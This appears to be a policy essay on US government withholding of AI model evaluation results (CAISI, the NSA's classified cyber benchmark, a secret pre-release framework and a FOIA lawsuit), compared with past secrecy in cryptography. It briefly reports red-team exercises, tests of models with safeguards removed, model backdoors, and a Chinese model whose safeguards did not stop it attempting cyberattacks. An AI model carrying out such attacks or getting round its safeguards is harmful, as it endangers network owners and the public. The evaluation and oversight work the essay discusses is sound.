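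NNSA is expanding its ability to test AI. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million project, begun in December 2025, to improve NNSA's computer systems. Part of the money is for AI infrastructure, because the agency cannot evaluate models quickly with its existing equipment. The rest is for tracking wildfires and assessing radiological accidents. The fund does not say which companies' models NNSA will test, so it is unclear whether they still include Claude.

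## Federal tests of frontier models and the reported 2026 halt to publishing them

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems companies build, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its work belongs with the defense-funded cases because defense and intelligence agencies join the tests, and its findings reportedly moved from a public channel to a restricted one in June 2026.

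The agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. The Biden administration created it in November 2024, when CAISI was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies participated. They lend experts and equipment, develop tests with CAISI and hold joint red-team exercises. A CAISI result may therefore rest partly on a defense agency's knowledge, which gives that agency a reason to object to publication.

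Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### More than 40 evaluations, a handful of reports

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test the companies' models before release and study them afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and testers cannot measure that ability while the model keeps refusing. The results are also more sensitive, because they describe what someone could do with a model after getting around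 its safeguards.

NIST wrote that the agreements also allow for testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would be tested in such environments, but NIST did not say this or give the number of classified tests.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that the developers had not yet released. It had published far fewer. The posts on NIST's website include at least four evaluations from before the announcement:

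- a joint test with the British government's AI institute, from the Biden years
- an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025
- an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in November 2025
- an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026.

That is roughly one published report for every ten completed evaluations. The ratio is approximate because one report can cover several models and NIST has not listed the 40 evaluations.

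Most of CAISI's results had never been public before the halt, and the three reports it had issued since taking that name all concerned Chinese models. Some accounts of the halt confuse the number of evaluations CAISI had completed with the number it had published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits CAISI with a "public track record of more than forty evaluations", which wrongly implies that the halt cut off a large supply of public reports.

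NIST has not explained why it published so few reports. Companies share unreleased models in confidence, and a report on one would reveal a future product. Writing reports also takes staff, and CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### What the Kimi K3 report told outsiders

When CAISI published its test of Kimi K3, people who defend computer networks got a few days' warning before attackers could run the model on their own machines. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. CAISI and the British institute published their results on July 23.

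The first of two main tests used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model can get toward turning a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest downloadable model for cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

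The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best models had completed it six and seven times.

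Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so with slightly worse luck the testers would have had no complete attack to report. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a path to the goal.

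The report is still useful. A hospital's security manager could learn from it that a free model can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once someone has given it initial access. A researcher could run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 to check the reported score of 32%. The testers also reported that the model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The report also contains some information about American models, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards and used them for comparison. It gives averages for the strongest ones without naming them, so a customer could not tell which product had reached step 28.5. But two governments evidently considered these averages safe to publish.

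NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a longer report from the same month, has appendices on the benchmarks, the test setup and the statistics. It describes the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. CAISI compares models on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI published its method along with the scores, which let statisticians outside the government criticize both.

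### The classified benchmark in the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

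The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps select. The order requires nondisclosure and confidentiality protections for the models and rules out a mandatory license.

The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had already been testing frontier models for cyber risks and had agreements with the companies that build them. The order told the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

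The order directs the agencies to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a public version. It is also ambiguous about who decides when to share. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, and that phrase most naturally refers to whether a model is covered. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read it as also letting the director decide when to share results (Budd, 2026). On that reading, civilian researchers would depend on an intelligence official for access to assessments.

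There are good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. The most realistic test of a model's hacking ability might use flaws that nobody has repaired, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. As in TrojAI, secrecy also keeps developers from tuning their systems to the test. But outsiders can't see whether the test measures what officials think it measures. People without clearances can't find mistakes in the NSA's benchmark the way any user of a public one, such as ExploitBench, can.

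The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, raised a practical doubt about the agencies in charge, noting that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under the Trump administration. A weakened agency may need outside criticism of its tests more than a strong one does, but a classified process allows less of it.

### The reported instruction to stop publishing

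The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, a week after the order, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The officials were reportedly concerned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue its evaluations and share them inside the government.

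The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and no written instruction appears to be public. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not confirm or deny the instruction, but told the newspaper that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Without the instruction's text, outsiders can't tell whether it covered every model or only American ones, or when it was supposed to end.

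Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on June 26. He supported the administration's security aims, praised the NSA's expertise, and warned that foreign governments might steal AI technology or poison the data that American systems learn from. He did not object to the classified benchmark.

Budd argued for publication partly because of competition with China. He pointed out that CAISI's reports had compared Chinese models with American ones and described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's, so businesses could avoid unsafe products. He also argued that published findings help future researchers and the private organizations that test AI. He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", to publish it. Neither official appears to have answered him publicly.

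His request would leave room to withhold dangerous details. But it would settle little by itself, because "to the extent possible" lets the same officials decide how much is possible.

### What NIST has published since

NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, about five weeks after the Journal's story, and the Kimi K3 results six days later. Its list of posts also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2 released in August. By early December the list included two pieces of general guidance, one on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, and the other a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

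Publication has partly resumed. CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese models and advice on methods, but NIST's list shows no report since June on an individual American model.

This conflicts with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 8 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which says that CAISI "stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, that is wrong. According to the same story, Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. If those systems were American, the story is closer to the truth, but CAISI had not been publishing reports devoted to American models in the year before June either.

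Someone who saw only the dates on NIST's list of reports would probably not guess that there had been a halt in June. Eleven weeks passed between the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but at least one earlier gap had been longer.

The instruction may have exempted Chinese models, officials may have relaxed it after Budd's letter, or they may have approved each report separately. An exemption would suit the administration because a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses warns American customers without hurting an American company. It would also let the administration show that the United States is ahead, as the DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 and the later ones did.

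The missing results for American models matter more to civilian safety researchers. Most of the strongest models are American, and CAISI can test them with the safeguards removed, which outsiders usually cannot do. If CAISI found that a model's dangerous abilities had grown faster than its developer reported, perhaps no one outside the government and the company would know.

### The August framework

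The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Officials reviewed it with companies at the White House on August 4 but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would receive the details.

People at the meetings disclosed some of the framework's contents. They told Axios that it covered only closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The Daily Signal reported the next day that the administration was considering adding open models.

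Leaving out open models limits what the secret tests can achieve. In July, CAISI found that a downloadable Chinese model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a network. CAISI's public reports therefore cover a kind of risk that the version of the framework the companies first saw does not.

Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on August 3, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted a public framework with a sound technical basis. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would make the decision, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix the problem.

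The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon's rules on technical documents also recommend keeping the main text unclassified and putting any classified material in an annex. Like Budd, the senators mentioned China, arguing that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers toward foreign ones.

### The lawsuit over seven pages

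Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials are choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The government first handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

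On October 30 the national cyber director's office refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and an index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One of the records is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

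The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and exemption 5 covers privileged internal material such as drafts and legal advice. Exemption 5 looks like the weakest for a finished framework, because it mainly protects discussion before a decision, and officials had described this document to companies. If a court rejected exemption 5, the government could still rely on the other two.

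The government also said it could not release any part of the document separately. This claim is hard to assess without seeing the pages, but it is a strong one to make about a document that explains how a voluntary program works. At least some of the contents, such as the 30-day review period, are presumably already in the published order.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said that the document was still changing. The second reason weakens over time. Agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them, as NIST was doing in the same months with its own guidance on testing AI.

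The security reason is harder to dismiss, but it does not apply equally to everything the government withheld. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Publishing the test questions could show attackers which skills to develop in their own models, a risk that does not apply to publishing the rules for an appeal.

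The threshold is somewhere in between. If it is a score on a secret test, an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number alone. But if officials also named the models that exceeded it, criminals would learn which ones were worth jailbreaking or stealing. Officials could reasonably publish the number and withhold each model's name, at least until the company had repaired its safeguards.

Keeping the rules private also affects competition. A company that attended the White House meeting knows roughly how officials will treat its next model, while a small developer may not know whether the framework applies to it. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were, or who was on the list of trusted partners. Campus Technology added that large companies already have the security teams and government contacts needed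 for a classified review.

The program is voluntary, but that only partly addresses these complaints. After the export order against Anthropic, a company would want to know the rules even if it were formally free to ignore them.

None of the critics' main proposals would require the government to publish an attack. CAISI could run a public benchmark such as ExploitBench on American models and report the scores by name, after giving each developer time to respond. Safety researchers could then compare the government's results with their own and see whether a model's public scores rose sharply from one version to the next, though they would still learn nothing about the NSA's benchmark.

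### Moving the center closer to the White House

The people who reportedly stopped the publications have gained more influence over CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes an article in The Information saying that three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around April. Cairncross may therefore already have been helping to manage CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

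A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters also told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which the center needs. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that it has changed a result, but a changed or missing result would be hard to detect. Outsiders have no list of the evaluations that CAISI completes and cannot compare its internal reports with the published ones.

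The center's current description of its duties does not commit it to publishing its findings either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. The center also looks for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems, which is close to what TrojAI's teams did. An unclassified finding about such a backdoor could still be CUI, or officials could withhold it.

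### The unpublished exercise of 2024

NIST kept results private before the NSA's classified benchmark existed. In October 2024, outside researchers attacked several AI systems in a red-team exercise that NIST helped organize at a security conference in Virginia. WIRED reported in 2025 that the researchers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but NIST never published its report on the exercise. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents at the end of the Biden administration for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

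That motive was unrelated to any concern about helping attackers, and no official appears to have classified the findings. Outside researchers took part in the exercise, which was not held in a secure facility. WIRED reported that the exercise also exposed shortcomings in NIST's guidance for testing AI, and that companies could have used the report to correct them.

The Freedom of Information Act is a limited remedy in such a case, because an agency may call an unpublished report a draft and withhold it under exemption 5, as the White House did with the framework. The researchers who took part know which attacks they tried, but without the report, they and everyone else lack NIST's analysis of all 139 attacks.

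## What secrecy did in cryptography research

Nobody can yet measure what civilians lost because NIST did not publish its 2024 report, or because other AI test results stayed secret. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages, has older secrets that their keepers have since revealed. Two date from the early 1970s, and the dates on the papers show how long outsiders took to make the same discoveries.

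### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to share a secret key first, so armed forces had to distribute vast amounts of key material safely. Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private for decrypting it.

James Ellis, a cryptographer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proved in January 1970 that people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he traces the idea to a wartime report on a telephone system in which the listener added noise to the line and later subtracted it. His proof relied on lookup tables too large to build, and he left the search for a practical version to colleagues who knew more number theory. One of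 them, Clifford Cocks, described one in November 1973.

A third colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way to agree on a key over a line that others can hear. Suppose two people openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other secretly picks 7, does the same calculation and sends 11. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder after dividing by 17. Both get 8, the shared key, which neither of them sent. The method's security depends on how hard it is to work back from the remainders to the secret powers when the numbers are very large.

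Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who worked outside government, proposed the general idea in June 1976 and published a method almost identical to Williamson's that November. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. Public research was therefore more than six years behind Ellis's idea, but less than three and a half years behind Cocks's working version. Researchers outside government went from the first public paper to RSA in ten months, while GCHQ took almost four years to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. This comparison makes the outside researchers look slightly faster than they were, because Diffie and Hellman had thought about the problem before they published.

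The secret helped the intelligence agencies by keeping good encryption away from the people they listened to. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history center, quotes Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician who feared in 1979 that public-key products would make the work of the agency's analysts harder, and that its technical advantage would erode as the world learned more. But the secrecy also left civilians without the method for about three years. GCHQ seems to have gained little from the head start, since Ellis wrote in December 1977 that people were only just starting to consider applications.

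GCHQ also did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, although an NSA memo of October 1976 had already described the idea as "a 'SECRET' no longer". In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub and asked him how he had invented the method. Ellis replied, "that is what you did". Diffie later accepted GCHQ's claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

Bomgardner concludes that "the cryptologic world did not end" when the method became public and that the NSA continued to do its job. The conclusion is believable, but it comes from the agency's own historians, and outsiders cannot count the messages that better encryption kept the NSA from reading.

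### The attack that IBM kept quiet

The other secret was a way to break ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed a cipher with technical advice from the NSA, and in 1977 the government adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith (1994), who had been on the design team, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

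DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the message with part of the secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes. By 1974 IBM's team knew about an attack on such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Both messages in a pair are encrypted with the same key, so the key's effect cancels out when the attacker compares their inputs to an S-box.

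The S-box's output differences are less evenly spread. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread across all 16 possible differences would give 2. An attacker who follows such tendencies from round to round can work out parts of the key.

IBM's team therefore chose S-boxes in which no output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and connected them so that any difference would spread to many S-boxes. Each S-box involved cuts the attacker's chances by at least a factor of four. If the S-boxes behave independently, a pattern that runs through 20 of them holds for at most about one pair of messages in a trillion.

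Researchers working in the open took about 16 years to publish the method. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. They later estimated that an attacker would need about 160 trillion chosen messages to break all 16 rounds. Coppersmith considered this infeasible because the attacker would have to get the target machine to encrypt them all.

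The secret knowledge had thus strengthened a public standard and made banks safer from an attack they had never heard of. Anyone could also study DES and try to break it, so there was eventually public evidence of how well it resisted the attack, which is not the case for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

According to Coppersmith, IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the American advantage over other countries. That advantage depended on other people's ciphers staying weak. FEAL's designers lacked the warning IBM's team had, and users of ciphers like theirs were exposed to anyone who knew the attack.

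Secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Many people suspected that the design had been left unexplained to hide a trap door, and Coppersmith wrote partly to show that the secrecy had concealed a strength. His account did not remove all doubt. Adi Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack since then, and Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that Coppersmith chose not to answer.

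### Voluntary review and the Corson report

After Diffie and Hellman's paper, academics and the NSA argued over whether researchers outside government could publish on cryptography without the agency's consent. In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education had convened at the NSA's urging, suggested a compromise. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish. An advisory committee would hear disagreements. Taking part and complying would both be voluntary. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented, arguing against any such restraint.

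A government contractor can find it hard to refuse a request even when compliance is voluntary. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which sold a great deal to the government, agreed. But the agreement did not bind others who had read the paper. A reviewer had given a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

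Dale Corson's panel at the National Academy of Sciences made the broader case for openness in 1982. It argued for "security by accomplishment", in which the United States would stay ahead of its rivals by making discoveries faster. Secrecy slows discovery because scientists lose the criticism and ideas of others. The panel accepted some limits on university research, but only if the technology was developing quickly, had direct military uses, would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit, and was not available from a less careful source. Public-key encryption would have failed the last condition as soon as Diffie and Hellman published. Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research followed the report.

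### The NSA's request to AI companies

In 2026 the NSA again wanted outsiders to hold back cryptography research, this time companies whose AI models could do much of the work. At first the companies published their findings. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The HAWK attack took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

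In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early.

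The joint statement does not mention a pause in research, but a New York Times story of December 3 did, as summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA had reportedly asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause the research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

Reports differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. One source said Anthropic paused in October, yet Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods, on November 30. Perhaps the pause did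 not cover finished work.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. This is a better argument for a pause in the research than for a ban on publication, since a thief can still take unpublished results from a company's computers. But the companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do. If they stop, they may release a model without knowing that it can break a cipher.

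Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that companies should coordinate with security agencies when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess and repair them. But people come to trust a cipher when it survives public attempts to break it, and she does not think anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited her argument in their joint statement, although they had reportedly accepted a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds.

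The NSA is considering further rules, according to the Reuters story. One, much like the 1981 scheme, would give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results found with AI. Another would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

### Where AI assurance differs

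A secret is worth less if others will soon discover the same thing. Open researchers took over three years to rediscover Cocks's method and about 16 years to rediscover IBM's attack. General findings about AI would probably stay secret for less time, because many laboratories study the same public models and AI can now do part of the searching. Two companies made the December findings separately within months of each other, which is some evidence for this, but they did not specify whether they had found the same weaknesses and are withholding the exact dates. A flaw in the Army's sign reader could stay secret for longer, because few outsiders can examine the truck or its model.

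Cryptographers also have better remedies. IBM could build a defense into DES before anyone used it, and the owners of today's vulnerable systems can move to post-quantum standards. A researcher who withholds an attack until they move knows roughly what she is waiting for. A trojan may have no complete fix, so a rule that delayed publication until it was fixed could keep the finding secret indefinitely. Immediate publication would also inform attackers, but users who know about the danger can at least stop using the model or keep it away from important decisions.

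The comparison between cryptography and AI is closest for flaws that many civilian systems share. Many products depend on the same few AI models, just as millions of people depend on the same few ciphers. By contrast, a trojan in a model that one contractor built for the Army may affect no civilians.

For shared flaws, the NSA's public warning of December 2 suggests a middle course between secrecy and publication. The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without revealing the attacks, and Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their plans. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, also fell sharply. An agency that found a trojan in a popular AI model could likewise name the model and tell people to replace it, while keeping the trigger secret. Such a warning would be less useful if the weakness were common to all such models, because users would have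 nothing safer to switch to.
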